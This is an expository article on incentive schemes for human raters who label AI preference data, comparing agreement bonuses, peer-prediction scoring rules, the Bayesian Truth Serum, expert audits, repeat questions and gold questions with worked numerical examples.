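Whether a rater is in the minority depends on who else the requester hires. Chua and colleagues cite a 2024 survey of young Malaysians in which 49 per cent supported keeping privileges for Malays and other indigenous groups and 48 per cent supported treating everyone equally. Among Malay respondents, 73 per cent supported the privileges, while 65 per cent of East Malaysian respondents supported equal treatment. An East Malaysian rater who favours equal treatment would therefore agree with 65 per cent of co-workers from her own region, but at most 27 per cent of Malay co-workers. The respondents were giving political opinions, not choosing between AI answers, but raters judge answers on such topics too. In MultiPref, refusals and safety were among the more common reasons for disagreement, and *Diverging Preferences* cites earlier findings that judgements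 of offensive language vary with people's background and identity.

Chua and colleagues also cite Prabhakaran and others (2021), who found that majority voting can under-represent sociodemographic groups. Agreement pay adds a financial penalty for raters in the minority. Suppose 70% of raters prefer one answer, 30% prefer the other, and the bonus for matching another rater is $2. An honest rater then expects $1.40 if she is in the majority and $0.60 if she isn't, for equally careful work.

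The penalty is larger if the requester drops people for low agreement. Suppose the same 30 per cent of raters prefer the shorter answer on every pair, and the requester keeps only people who match co-workers on at least 60 of 100 labels. About 99 per cent of the majority pass, and almost everyone who prefers short answers fails. The remaining raters choose the longer answer every time, even though 30 per cent of the original raters honestly preferred the shorter one.

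Raters who give unusual answers are not necessarily careless. Ghafouri and colleagues found that demographic, ideological and psychological characteristics explained almost none of the variation in how consistent PluriHarms raters were. But the less consistent half rated prompts as 13 points less harmful on average, and removing highly inconsistent raters changed the majority verdict on 18.6 per cent of prompts. Part of the difference in ratings may come from the scale, because someone who scores nearly everything close to 100 has little room to contradict herself. A requester who filters on consistency may still shift her data towards a stricter view of harm.

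### Writing down one standard

Many requesters would reply that they want raters to apply a standard, not to represent the population's preferences. A bank training a customer-service model wants answers that follow its rules, so a rater who picks an answer out of a personal taste for a chattier style has made a mistake. With a written standard, there is again a correct answer, and raters can expect honest co-workers to look for the same one.

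*Two Contrasting Data Annotation Paradigms for Subjective NLP Tasks* (2021) reports an experiment that shows how much instructions can affect agreement. Three groups of 20 people labelled 200 posts. One group judged whether they personally felt a post was hateful. Another used detailed guidelines to decide whether it met the criteria for hate speech. Agreement was 73.9 per cent in the first group, with a kappa of 0.20, and 93.7 per cent in the group with guidelines, with a kappa of 0.78.

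We can use these figures to work out whether an agreement bonus would have rewarded honesty. In the personal group, about 80 per cent of all labels must have been the same. A rater whose honest choice was the rarer label could expect only 36 per cent of her co-workers to agree, so a bonus would have paid her to misreport. Raters would also have matched more often by always giving the common label (80 per cent) than by reading and answering honestly (74 per cent). With detailed guidelines, a rater who honestly chose the rarer label could expect 82 per cent agreement. Reading and answering honestly would have produced a match 94 per cent of the time, compared with 83 per cent for always giving the common label. With the guidelines, a bonus would therefore have rewarded both careful reading and honest answers.

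A brief definition of hate speech did not have the same effect. The third group received only that definition, along with the same question about criteria, and its kappa was 0.15. An instruction to choose the more "helpful, honest and harmless" answer is probably closer to such a definition than to detailed guidelines.

Guidelines for preference pairs could settle many disputes about length and formatting, but they can also give raters a new shortcut. Suppose the rule is "if both answers are correct, choose the shorter one". Both answers are correct in 80 per cent of pairs. In the rest, only one is correct, and it is the shorter one half the time. A rater who always chooses the shorter answer makes the right choice on 90 per cent of pairs without checking any facts. If her co-workers apply the rule perfectly, reading the answers carefully raises her chance of agreeing with them by only 10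 percentage points, so the bonus must be 3 dollars to compensate her for 30 cents' worth of reading. If her only alternative were guessing, the bonus would need to be only 60 cents.

It is also hard to tell whether raters use the guidelines. *Let Guidelines Guide You* (2024) notes that annotators usually don't record which guideline they based a label on. An earlier method asked them to, but they could choose the label first and then look for a guideline to fit it, and the reporting added work.

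Guidelines do not help a requester find out what people prefer. If she tells raters to favour short answers, they may agree 95 per cent of the time, but that only shows they can follow her instruction. She has also replaced their preferences with her own, which is reasonable for a bank's customer service but harder to defend for a model that millions of people ask about politics.

### Raters who want to steer the model

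So far we have assumed that raters care only about pay and effort, but some may also care what the model learns. Lehmann treats this as a different problem that needs different mechanisms, since these raters have a reason to misreport even when honest answers pay the most.

Hao and Duan (2024), in *Online Learning from Strategic Human Feedback in LLM Fine-Tuning*, study raters who report a probability that the first answer is better and want the combined result to move towards their own view. If the requester averages the reports, a rater can achieve this by exaggerating. Suppose four raters report 40 per cent on average and a fifth believes the probability is 70 per cent. An honest report from the fifth brings the average to 46 per cent, but a report of 100 per cent brings it to 52.

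The median normally resists this kind of exaggeration, because a rater whose report is already above the median can't move it by going higher. Hao and Duan find that this resistance fails in their model, where each rater wants the requester to pick her own report as the median. The raters all converge on some common number, which need not be anyone's real opinion. This result depends on the raters' goal, since someone who cared only about how close the median came to her own view would have no reason to join them.

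In Hao and Duan's scheme, every rater starts with the same weight. After each round, the developer learns which answers customers actually preferred and multiplies each rater's weight by

$$1 - \alpha \times (\text{average squared error of her reports}),$$

where $\alpha$ sets how quickly inaccurate raters lose influence. A rater who believes 70 per cent has an expected squared error of 0.21 if she says so and 0.30 if she says 100, so honesty preserves her weight best. Regret, measured here as the excess squared error compared with the best single rater, grows at most with the square root of the number of rounds. The guarantee is weak for short jobs. With 5 raters and 100 rounds, it allows an excess of 0.27 per round, although simply reporting 50 per cent every time would give an error of only 0.25.

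The model also leaves out part of the motive it starts from, because its raters value the weight they carry into later rounds but not the effect of their reports in the current one. A real campaigner might give up some future weight to shift a result she cares about, and in the last round she would have no future weight to lose. The simulations don't test this, since they generate both the raters' preferences and the customers' choices at random. The most important problem is that the scheme needs to know what customers preferred. A requester who knows that can check her raters against it, which is better than checking them against a co-worker's answer.

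Liu and colleagues contrast these raters with their own raters, who misreport only to save effort. When paid contractors misreport, they probably do so mainly to save effort, except perhaps on topics such as abortion or immigration.

An agreement bonus discourages a lone campaigner, meaning a rater who always chooses the answer that favours her party. If 80 per cent of her co-workers prefer the other answer, a bonus of 2 dollars makes each such choice cost her 1.20 dollars on average. An honest rater who shares her opinion loses just as much, and the requester can't tell the two apart. If campaigners make up more than half of the raters on a topic, everyone else earns more by voting with them.

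## Which agreement rules are designed for comparisons and rankings?

The rules so far treat each preference pair as a separate item, which suits a requester who collects one pair per prompt. But Ouyang and colleagues' contractors ranked between four and nine answers to each prompt, and pairs from the same ranking are related because a rater who prefers answer A to B and B to C will probably also prefer A to C.

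The Dasgupta–Ghosh score, which deducts the agreement that raters' habits would produce, assumes that items are interchangeable and independent. Suppose instead that three answers have a clear order that Ana and Ben always recognise. Both prefer A to B, and the requester bases Ana's deduction on Ben's choice between A and C. An answer that beats B also beats C two times in three. If the requester calls A the "first" answer in both pairs, the deduction averages 0.67 points and Ana keeps 0.33. If the requester calls C the first answer in the second pair, the deduction averages 0.33 and Ana keeps twice as much, 0.67, for the same work.

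A requester can assign the labels by coin toss, which makes the deduction correct on average and the problem tolerable. But she then ignores the information one comparison gives about another, which two newer rules use to set pay.

### Scoring one comparison against two others

Chen, Feng and Yu (2024), in *Carrot and Stick*, pay a rater according to two other people's choices on related pairs. Ana compares A with B, Ben compares C with B, and Carla compares C with A. Each report $s$ is 1 if the rater prefers the first answer named and −1 if she prefers the second. Ana's score is

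$$s_{\text{Ana}}\,s_{\text{Ben}} - s_{\text{Ana}}\,s_{\text{Carla}} = 2\big(\mathbf{1}[s_{\text{Ana}} = s_{\text{Ben}}] - \mathbf{1}[s_{\text{Ana}} = s_{\text{Carla}}]\big).$$

She gets a bonus for agreeing with Ben and a penalty for agreeing with Carla.

| Ben prefers | Carla prefers | Score if Ana chose A | Score if Ana chose B |
|---|---|---|---|
| C to B | A to C | 2 | −2 |
| C to B | C to A | 0 | 0 |
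| B to C | A to C | 0 | 0 |
| B to C | C to A | −2 | 2 |

Ana compares A with B, and her score depends on what Ben's and Carla's choices imply about that pair. If Ben prefers C to B and Carla prefers A to C, then A should also beat B, so Ana gains if she chose A and loses if she chose B. She scores zero when their choices imply nothing about her pair.

Suppose three answers have an order of quality that nobody knows beforehand. Careful raters pick the better of two neighbouring answers 80 per cent of the time, and the best over the worst 91 per cent of the time. If Ana finds A better than B, that suggests A is strong and B is weak, so the third answer, C, is more likely to beat B than to beat A. Ben then prefers C to B 61 per cent of the time, and Carla prefers C to A 39 per cent of the time. If Ana reports honestly, she scores 2 points when Ben picks C and Carla picks A, which happens 30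 per cent of the time, and −2 points when Ben picks B and Carla picks C, which happens 9 per cent of the time. She averages 0.42 points, compared with −0.42 for reporting the opposite and zero for tossing a coin. Each point must therefore be worth at least 71 cents to cover 30 cents of effort.

Ana could then lose 1.42 dollars on one comparison. Chen, Feng and Yu suggest adding 1 to every score, which they say leaves only scores of 2 and 0, but the lowest score would still be −1. Adding 2 does prevent losses, but it raises the average payment from 30 cents to 1.72 dollars. One of their theorems allows a cheaper solution, because it shows that a rater's incentives stay the same if the requester adds an amount that depends only on the other two reports. The requester can therefore add 2 points only when exactly one of Ben and Carla prefers C, which is the only case in which Ana could lose money.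 The average payment is then 86 cents, slightly less than the 94 cents that the same raters would earn from a plain agreement bonus. One drawback is that raters who all guess would still average 71 cents.

The rule's main practical advantage is that the requester doesn't have to buy second labels, since no two of these raters judge the same pair. She can score the three comparisons of three answers against one another if she counts a preference for A over C as the reverse of a preference for C over A. She should also shuffle the answers on each rater's screen, because some fixed arrangements would reward a rater for always clicking left. The construction in *Carrot and Stick* collects every pair in both orders and can require up to six times as many comparisons as the requester wanted.

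### The transitivity assumption

The proof that raters earn more by answering honestly relies on strong stochastic transitivity. Under this condition, if raters prefer A to B and B to C more than half the time, they must prefer A to C more often than they prefer A to B or B to C. The Bradley–Terry model always has this property. For example, if 70 per cent prefer A to B and 60 per cent prefer B to C, the model implies that 78 per cent prefer A to C.

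Chen, Feng and Yu also assume that raters have no reason to favour any answer before reading and that the same probabilities apply to all raters. Honest reporting is then an equilibrium, and no other equilibrium in which all raters use the same strategy pays more. Raters earn the same amount in the equilibrium where they all report the opposite of what they find. The model leaves out effort, although the paper suggests extending it to a choice between working and not working.

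Raters can lose points by answering honestly even when the preferred answers form a consistent order. In one of the paper's examples, raters order neighbouring answers correctly 90 per cent of the time but recognise that the best is better than the worst only 60 per cent of the time. A rater who finds A better than B should then expect Ben to prefer C to B 45 per cent of the time and Carla to prefer C to A 55 per cent of the time. She loses 0.21 points on average by answering honestly. AI answers might show this pattern if each differs from the next by one obvious flaw, but the best and worst differ in so many ways that raters struggle to compare them.

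### Tests on sushi and music

Chen, Feng and Yu used existing rankings of ten kinds of sushi to calculate what people would have earned under the rule. They selected 249 women with similar ages and regional backgrounds who had taken more than five minutes over their rankings. For each woman, they drew three kinds of sushi and two other women at random and scored her comparison. They repeated this 100 times and averaged the scores.

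In this group, 76.3 per cent had a positive average score, compared with about half when everyone's answers were random. The mean was 0.137. Among all 5,000 people in the dataset, the figures were 78.5 per cent and 0.138. In smaller groups, the share with a positive average score ranged from 69.6 per cent among 23 women from the Hokuriku region to 84.2 per cent among 146 women and girls aged 5 to 29.

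Majority preferences in the selected group were consistent for all 120 sets of three, but only 83 sets met the strong condition. The rule therefore rewarded most people's real answers even though nearly a third of the sets violated the assumption behind the proof. But the mean score of 0.138 is a weak incentive. If a comparison took 30 cents' worth of effort, the requester would have to pay $2.17 per point, and a rater could gain or lose $4.35 on each comparison. Even after 100 comparisons, if all raters had the same expected score, about one in six would have a total at or below zero by chance.

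A second version of the rule, for yes-or-no questions in a social network, rewards a person for giving the same answer as a friend and penalises her for giving the same answer as a non-friend. The researchers tried it on 1,892 users of Last.fm, a music service, counting whether each user listened to a given artist as the user's answer. For Lady Gaga, whom 32 per cent listened to, 76 per cent of users would have had a positive score, and the mean score was 0.37. Random answers averaged close to zero. The results were weaker for the Beatles, with 68.5 per cent of users scoring above zero and a mean of 0.137. They were also weaker for less popular artists, because almost nobody has a friend who listens to them.

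In both tests, people had answered without expecting payment under these rules, so the results show how well the model fits real tastes, but not whether the payments would change anyone's behaviour.

### Paying for similar rankings

If a rater has to read three answers anyway, the requester can ask her to rank them all. In *Information Elicitation by Ordinal Agreement*, Chen and colleagues pay for agreement between whole rankings. The payment uses the Kendall tau distance $d$, which is the number of pairs that two rankings put in opposite orders. With $M$ answers, a rater's score against one co-worker is

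$$\binom{M}{2} - 2d.$$

One agreement rule for rankings gives a rater a point for every pair of answers that she and another rater put in the same order, and takes away a point for every pair they put in different orders. If Ana ranks three answers A, B, C and Ben ranks them B, A, C, they agree on two pairs and differ only on A and B, so Ana scores 2 − 1 = 1. With three answers, identical rankings score 3 and opposite rankings score −3.

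The rule relies on an assumption that Chen and colleagues call stochastic order consistency. If two possible sets of impressions differ only in a swap between two answers, a rater must be more likely to form the set with those two in their true order, whatever she thinks of the rest. As with the bonus-penalty rule, raters must have no reason to favour any answer beforehand, but they may differ in accuracy, which the bonus-penalty model doesn't allow.

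Several standard models satisfy the assumption, including the Thurstone model, in which a rater sees each answer's true quality plus a normally distributed error. The assumption can fail if very large errors are common. Suppose two answers have true qualities of 0 and 2, and the errors follow a Cauchy distribution, which produces many extreme values. The rater is then only 0.88 times as likely to see the qualities as −5 and −4, which is the right order, as to see them as −4 and −5, which is the wrong order.

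The raters in the previous example also fit the assumption if each pair in the wrong order makes a ranking a quarter as likely, as in the Mallows model. Two such raters agree on 73 per cent of pairs, about as often as the InstructGPT contractors did. The table gives Ana's chances of reaching each score against one honest co-worker.

| Ana's report | Scores 3 | Scores at least 1 | Scores at least −1 | Average score |
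|---|---|---|---|---|
| Her honest ranking | 42% | 82% | 97% | 1.41 |
| Two neighbouring answers swapped | 20% | 69% | 93% | 0.63 |
| A random ranking | 17% | 50% | 83% | 0 |
| Her honest ranking reversed | 3% | 18% | 58% | −1.41 |

Answering honestly gives Ana the highest average score and the best chance of reaching any given score, so it is her best choice even if she dislikes risk or would lose her job below a certain score.

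Ana can turn any dishonest ranking into her honest one by repeatedly swapping neighbouring answers that are in the wrong order. Each swap changes only one pairwise comparison. It adds two points if the co-worker ranks that pair in the new order and subtracts two if not. By the order-consistency assumption, the gain is more likely than the loss, however the co-worker ranks everything else. Each swap therefore makes high scores more likely, so the honest ranking is more likely to score high than the dishonest one.

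The proof also holds when several co-workers each rank all the answers, but the guarantee can fail if they judge different pairs and Ana receives the sum of her scores. Suppose one perfectly accurate co-worker compares A with B, another compares A with C, and a third guesses between B and C. Ana finds the order to be A, B, C. If she reports this, she disagrees with both accurate co-workers when the true order is B, C, A or C, B, A, a 4.8 per cent chance. If she reports B, A, C instead, she disagrees with both only when the true order is C, A, B, a 3.8 per cent chance. The honest report still gives her the highest average score, but no longer the lowest risk of the worst score. When raters have different sets of answers, Chen and colleagues therefore score each rater against one randomly chosen co-worker. Unlike the bonus-penalty rule, this one also needs a second person to rank each pair.

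The researchers simulated 25 raters ranking 30 items, 600 times under both the Thurstone and the Mallows models. Whatever the payment level, honest raters were more likely to reach it than raters who submitted random rankings. The researchers also drew groups of 25 real rankings from data on ten kinds of sushi. High payments were clearly more common for the real rankings, but the advantage didn't hold at every payment level. When the researchers made between 1 and 45 random swaps of neighbouring items in one person's ranking, that person's average payment fell as the number of swaps rose.

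They also measured how quickly a rater's expected payment fell as her judgements became less accurate, relative to how much the payment varied by chance. As the number of items grew, the Kendall tau rule outperformed six other scoring methods in the Thurstone model and two in the Mallows model. The other methods included the bonus-penalty rule, but the researchers treated its pairs as independent tasks, so the comparison may understate how well it works on related ones.

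### Do the assumptions fit AI answers?

Like plain output agreement, both rules reward raters if everyone always prefers the longer answer. Those choices form a perfectly consistent order, and both rules reward consistency. The table continues the example with three answers. In the last row, 70 per cent of raters always prefer longer answers and 30 per cent always prefer shorter ones.

| Situation | Average bonus-penalty score | Average Kendall tau score |
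|---|---|---|
| Everyone reads carefully | 0.42 | 1.41 |
| Everyone goes by length | 0.67 | 3.00 |
| A rater in the 30 per cent minority reports honestly | −0.27 | −1.20 |

Chen and colleagues acknowledge the problem of "cheap signals", such as reviewers ranking papers by the authors' institutions. They suggest shuffling and rephrasing the answers for each rater to prevent coordination. Raters could still coordinate on length if the answers were only shuffled. Rephrasing could hide length, but raters would then be judging different texts, so a requester couldn't learn which wording people prefer.

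The bonus-penalty rule allows a simpler defence against a cue that the requester knows about. She can score Ana's comparison using a third answer that is longer than both of Ana's answers or shorter than both. If everyone judges by length, Ben and Carla both choose the third answer or both reject it, so Ana scores zero. Careful raters still average 0.42 if length is unrelated to quality. The requester can't do this when Ana compares the longest answer in a set with the shortest, because every other answer falls between them in length. She could leave that pair unscored, since a rater who sees only two answers can't tell whether they are the unscored pair.

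It is also unclear whether AI answers have a common underlying order. Chen, Feng and Yu consider this a reasonable assumption when people judge the answers' quality, because those judgements are widely shared. The assumption seems safe for three solutions to an equation, two of which contain mistakes, but less safe for ordinary preference data, where *Diverging Preferences* linked many disagreements to length, formatting and taste. Raters may also expect longer answers to be better before reading them, which both models rule out.

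As with plain output agreement, differing tastes do no harm as long as raters don't know which side is larger. But if Ana knows she is in the minority, as in the last row of the table, she has an incentive under either rule to report the opposite of what she prefers. Chen, Feng and Yu illustrate this danger with a buyer who loves new technology but whose payment depends on two people who want a cheap, reliable phone. They also argue, from their results for all 5,000 sushi raters, that the rule is robust to some differences between people. However, sushi tastes are a mild test because a majority order existed for every set of three.

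Scoring raters against people like themselves, as in the Last.fm test, helps only some minorities. Suppose a requester applies this rule to the young Malaysians surveyed, rewarding an East Malaysian rater for agreeing with someone from her region and penalising her for agreeing with a Malay rater. If she supports equal treatment, she agrees with 65 per cent of East Malaysians and at most 27 per cent of Malays, so she earns more by answering honestly. If she supports privileges for Malays and other indigenous groups, she agrees with at most 35 per cent of East Malaysians and with 73 per cent of Malays, so she earns more by giving the answer typical of her region instead of her own.

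### Rewarding surprisingly common answers

A different approach is to ask raters what they think others will say. Prelec (2004), in *A Bayesian truth serum for subjective data*, proposed a method that gives high scores to answers that are more common than people predicted, even if few people gave them. Each rater answers two questions:

1. Which answer do you prefer?
2. What percentage of the other raters will prefer each answer?

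The score for the first question is

$$\ln\left(\frac{\text{actual share of raters who chose the answer}}{\text{average predicted share}}\right),$$

where the average is a geometric mean. A second part of the score rewards accurate predictions, so that raters have a reason to take the second question seriously.

The method works because people treat their own preference as evidence about others. In the earlier example, raters expect about 80 per cent of people to prefer the longer answer, and they are as confident as if they had seen ten people choose. After reading the pair, those who prefer the longer answer predict that 18 per cent will choose the shorter one, while those who prefer the shorter answer, including Ana, predict 27 per cent. Ana therefore thinks that most people underestimate how common her preference is.

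If Ana is right that 27 per cent of raters will choose the shorter answer, the average prediction of that share is 20 per cent. Choosing the shorter answer then scores ln(27.3/20.3) = 0.29, and choosing the longer one scores −0.09. Averaged over all the shares she considers possible, the scores are 0.17 and −0.10, so she should answer honestly and choose the shorter one, although a plain agreement bonus would have paid her more for choosing the longer one.

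Prelec's method also gives raters a reason to read the pair, which no plain agreement bonus could do in this example. A careful and honest rater averages 0.042 points on the first question, and one who always chooses the longer answer averages −0.012. The requester would have to pay about $5.60 per point for that difference to cover 30 cents of effort. If everyone chooses the longer answer and predicts that everyone will, they all score zero because the answer is exactly as common as predicted.

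These benefits require many raters per pair. Lehmann notes that it takes at least 16 answers to check a prediction that one person in 16 will choose something. At 16 answers per pair, a requester with a budget for 10,000 labels could cover only 625 pairs, and each rater would also have to make a prediction. Later versions work with two or three raters, but Lehmann finds that such improvements usually complicate the methods.

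The method also assumes that raters start with the same beliefs and differ only in what they learn from the pair. Lehmann reports that people in publicly available datasets often start with very different beliefs. The method therefore doesn't guarantee that honest answers pay best, and in at least one study they didn't. Some dishonest equilibria also pay raters at least as much as honesty does.

In most experiments with the Bayesian Truth Serum, researchers told participants that honest answers would maximise their reward but didn't explain the scoring. Weaver and Prelec (2013), in *Creating Truth-Telling Incentives with the Bayesian Truth Serum*, asked people which names and terms they recognised, a third of which didn't exist. Participants whose pay depended on their scores claimed to recognise fewer of the invented items than those on a flat fee. When the researchers added a small payment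 for every item participants claimed to recognise, people on the flat fee claimed more invented ones, but the scoring and the message about honesty removed almost all of this effect.

Another of their experiments asked people how much of their earnings they would give away. People gave 44 per cent when the donation was real and said they would give 77 per cent when it was hypothetical. With the truth serum and the message about honesty, the hypothetical figure was 47 per cent. Barrage and Lee (2010) found a weaker effect when students voted on whether to donate to a public good. Support was 40 per cent in real votes, 81 per cent in hypothetical votes and 66 per cent in hypothetical votes with the truth serum. The truth serum made only women and inexperienced participants more honest.

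Baillon and colleagues (2022) found no difference between the truth serum and a flat fee in people's answers about their health, well-being and language knowledge. When the researchers preselected an answer, people paid under the truth serum were slightly less likely to keep it, which may mean they made more effort.

These studies can't separate the effect of the scoring from the effect of the message. In one experiment, Weaver and Prelec left out the message and showed participants their scores after each question. Participants claimed to recognise fewer invented items as the survey went on, which Lehmann counts as evidence for the scoring. But recognising a name takes a second, and the researchers knew which names were invented. A rater comparing two long answers needs far more effort to form a judgment she can report honestly.

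## When do audits or repeat questions serve better than a co-worker's answer?

All the rules so far pay Ana according to what other raters say. The requester can instead compare Ana's label with an expert's, or with the accepted answer to a gold question. The requester can also show Ana the same pair twice and see whether she makes the same choice.

### Checking against an expert

In *How Humans Help LLMs*, Liu and colleagues model a rater who judges some of her pairs carefully and tosses a coin on the rest. To estimate how many she judges carefully, the requester has an expert label a random sample of the same pairs and counts the matches. Suppose the expert agrees with careful raters on 73 per cent of pairs. A rater who judges every pair carefully matches on 73 per cent of the sample, and one who judges only four in five carefully matches on 68.4 per cent. Detecting such a small difference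 takes a large sample.

The table shows how many checks the requester needs to tell these two raters apart if she accepts a 10 per cent risk of misjudging either one. The calculation applies to any check that a rater guessing at random would pass half the time.

| How often a careful rater passes | How often a rater who reads 80% of pairs passes | Checks needed |
|---|---|---|
| 68% | 64.4% | 1,130 |
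| 73% | 68.4% | 640 |
| 90% | 82% | 120 |
| 99% | 89.2% | 35 |

Liu and colleagues calculated a lower limit on the errors that any audit would make on four preference datasets, even if the auditor knew how the population splits on every pair. Three of the datasets (PKU-SafeRLHF, HelpSteer and UltraFeedback) needed between 100 and 500 checks to bring the errors down to what the paper calls a reasonable level. The fourth, Skywork, needed far fewer because in most of its pairs one answer is clearly better.

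The same formula shows that an auditor needs many more pairs when the population is closely divided on them, because careful labels on such pairs look almost random. To tell the two raters in the table apart with the same total risk of error, an auditor would need at least about 30 pairs if every pair split the population 90/10, 250 if the split were 70/30, and 1,100 if it were 60/40.

Only the HelpSteer splits come from human scores. For the other three datasets, Liu and colleagues used GPT-4's scores or reward models' predictions, so the sample sizes are rough. But their practical conclusion doesn't depend on the exact figures. If a rater labels 1,000 pairs a week, the requester would have to audit a few hundred of them. A company that can pay experts for that much work could have them label the data instead, and it would still need a way to check the experts.

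### Asking the same rater again

A repeat question checks a rater's answer against her own earlier answer instead of an expert's. The requester includes some pairs twice in the batch and counts how often the two choices match. Liu and colleagues assume that a rater who chooses at random repeats her earlier choice half the time, and that a careful rater does so with probability $1 - \delta/2$, where $\delta$ measures how much her judgement wavers. In their main simulations $\delta$ is 0.02, so a careful rater repeats 99 per cent of her choices.

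A rater with unusual tastes can still pass a repeat-question check, because if she likes short answers on Monday, she should still like them on Thursday. With $\delta$ = 0.02, 35 repeats are as effective as 640 expert checks at 73 per cent agreement.

How useful repeat questions are depends on why raters disagree. Suppose raters split 70/30 on a pair of answers. Repeat questions work well if seven in ten raters firmly prefer the first answer. But if every rater wavers and picks the first answer seven times in ten, a rater agrees with herself only 58 per cent of the time, as often as she agrees with a stranger, and the requester learns no more from a repeat than from a co-worker's label. In general, repeats are more informative than expert checks if careful raters match themselves more often than they match the expert.

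Liu and colleagues simulated the errors of the repeat check using values of $\delta$ that they chose, and did not measure how often raters match themselves. They argue that $\delta$ should be small for a committed rater. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) includes a small test with real people. Participants compared pairs of chatbot answers to questions they had once asked ChatGPT. One answer in each pair drew on personal information about them. Ten participants judged the same pairs again three days later, without seeing their earlier choices. They preferred the same answer in 51 of 75 cases, or 68 per cent. The rate was 73.9 per cent when they had first called an answer "much better" and 58.6 per cent when they had called it "slightly better".

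If these participants read everything carefully, $\delta$ was 0.64, more than three times the highest value in Liu and colleagues' sensitivity analysis of payments. Repeat questions would then need 1,130 checks, more than would be needed with an expert who agrees with careful raters 73 per cent of the time. If $\delta$ was 0.02, the participants read only about 37 per cent of the pairs. We can't tell from the data which is closer to the truth. The sample is also tiny, and since participants could answer "about the same", some of the 24 mismatches may be preferences that weakened rather than reversed. Even so, the lower figure for slight preferences is a reason for caution, because repeat questions are supposed to help most on close pairs.

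*Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026) reports much more consistent raters. They rated the similarity of two responses on a five-point scale, and saw some pairs again after a substantial delay with the order reversed. Every repeated rating was within one point of the original. This is a lenient standard, since two random ratings would meet it 52 per cent of the time. Similarity is also probably easier to judge consistently than quality.

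The model also assumes that a rater who reads a pair carefully the first time will do so again when it is repeated. If Ana instead decides separately each time, and reads carefully 80 per cent of the time, she reads carefully both times for only 64 per cent of repeated pairs. Her two answers then match on 81 per cent of repeats instead of 89. A requester who used Liu and colleagues' formula would conclude that Ana reads only 64 per cent of her pairs carefully.

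### Memory and fixed shortcuts

A rater can pass a repeat question without reading it if she remembers where she clicked. She doesn't need to remember every pair, and unusual ones are easy to remember, such as a refried-bean recipe in the style of "Jabberwocky". The requester can wait longer before repeating a pair, but then honest raters have more time to change their minds, and contractors may have left.

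Fixed rules are a worse problem. The next table assumes that an expert agrees with careful raters 73 per cent of the time, that longer answers are no better than shorter ones, and that the requester reverses the order of the answers when repeating a question.

| Rater's behaviour | Matches the expert | Matches her own earlier choice |
|---|---|---|
| Reads carefully | 73% | 99% if $\delta$ = 0.02 |
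| Clicks at random | 50% | 50% |
| Clicks at random, but remembers 60% of her choices | 50% | 80% |
| Always clicks left | 50% | 0% |
| Always chooses the longer answer | 50% | 100% |

Repeating a question with the two responses in reverse order exposes a rater who always clicks left, because she contradicts herself every time. It doesn't catch a rater who chooses by length, because her answers are consistent. Liu and colleagues' model leaves her out, since its careless raters only choose at random. A rater who follows a chatbot's recommendations would also pass if the chatbot gave the same recommendation both times.

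A rater who judges responses by length can pass repeat questions even if her co-workers don't use the same shortcut. She passes at least as often as she would by reading the responses, and with no effort, so no bonus for passing can make reading her best choice. Repeat questions can therefore identify raters who click at random, but a bonus based on them alone pays raters to find a rule and stick to it.

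### Turning checks into pay

Shortcuts aside, suppose Ana sees every pair twice and earns a bonus when her two choices match. Reading the pair both times takes 60 cents' worth of effort and raises her chance of a match from 50 to 99 per cent, so the bonus has to be about $1.22, and the requester expects to pay $1.21 for the two labels. Under the peer rule with an agreement rate of 73 per cent, two labels would cost $1.90 in bonuses. But if careful raters match themselves only 68 per cent of the time, the repeat bonus rises to $3.33 and the expected payment to $2.27.

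The requester can pay for every match, which makes pay linear in the score, or pay one larger bonus if the rater reaches a threshold, such as 90 matches out of 100. Either way, she does worse than if she could observe the rater's care directly, mainly because raters who dislike risk want extra pay for an uncertain reward.

With linear pay, luck averages out over the $n$ checks and the gap shrinks as $1/n$. With a single bonus it shrinks only as $1/\sqrt{n \log n}$, because the rater adjusts her effort to the pass mark. If she is almost certain to pass, she can read a little less and keep nearly the same chance of the bonus. As more checks make the measurement more precise, she can work closer to the mark. Her margin above it shrinks roughly as $\sqrt{\log n / n}$, so she always runs a noticeable risk of falling short.

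A requester with 100 checks who wants to halve the gap needs 200 checks with linear pay and about 320 with a single bonus. To cut it to a tenth, she needs 1,000 checks with linear pay and about 5,400 with a single bonus. These rates describe only how fast each gap shrinks, not its initial size. Liu and colleagues also prove that no other form of pay closes the gap faster than the rate $1/n$. They contrast this with a 2023 result by Frick, Iijima and Ishii, in which raters can choose only from a few fixed levels of effort. A single bonus then closes the gap exponentially fast, because raters can't reduce their effort by small amounts.

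In the paper's simulations, linear pay with 100 repeats leaves the requester within about 0.04 per cent of the ideal payoff. In another simulation with the same assumptions, the best single bonus leaves her 5.5 per cent short, partly because Liu and colleagues searched a coarse set of bonuses and allowed no base pay.

The requester also needs fewer checks when each one is more informative. At the simulated effort level, the requester needs about 25 times as many expert checks at 73 per cent agreement as repeat questions at 99 per cent agreement to get equally close to the ideal. The advantage of repeat questions was largest on PKU, where many pairs are close, and smaller on the other three datasets. These results again assume that $\delta$ is small.

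If the requester doesn't know how a rater will respond to a bonus, she can learn by trial and error. Liu and colleagues simulated an algorithm that chose among 30 combinations of bonus and mark and tried promising ones more often. Over the last 200 of 1,500 rounds, it achieved 99.6 per cent of the payoff from the best combination. A simpler method that tried each combination once and kept the apparent winner achieved 88.6 per cent. But each round used 100 repeated pairs. At one round a week, 1,500 rounds would take almost 29 years, and the rater's behaviour would have to stay the same throughout.

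### Gold questions

Gold questions need accepted answers, which most preference pairs don't have. In their 2025 paper on golden questions, Liu and colleagues set two criteria for finding the exceptions. The answer should be nearly certain, because otherwise a rater who gives a different one may honestly disagree. The question should also look like the rest of the batch, so that raters treat it the same way.

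The paper finds such pairs with an existing reward model, which estimates the probability that people prefer the first answer in each pair. The requester keeps the pairs for which this probability is furthest from one half, and human experts can then remove doubtful cases. Liu and colleagues tested a Skywork reward model on six datasets of human preferences. For most datasets, its prediction matched the recorded human choice more than 90 per cent of the time on the tenth of pairs where it was most certain. If careful raters give the accepted answer about that often, the requester needs around 120 gold questions to tell a fully careful rater from one who reads 80 per cent of her pairs. The paper recommends using a few tens, or up to a hundred.

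Liu and colleagues then recruited 90 people through Prolific to compare these gold questions with a common type of attention check, an instruction to "select the first option". For each type of check, they compared accuracy on the ordinary questions between participants who answered every check correctly and those who missed at least one. The difference was larger with the gold questions. Anyone who reads the instruction knows that it is a check, so passing it is weak evidence of how she treats other items.

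The experiment compared two kinds of check and shows that gold questions are better at identifying careful raters. It didn't compare different kinds of pay, so it doesn't show that paying for correct answers makes raters more careful.

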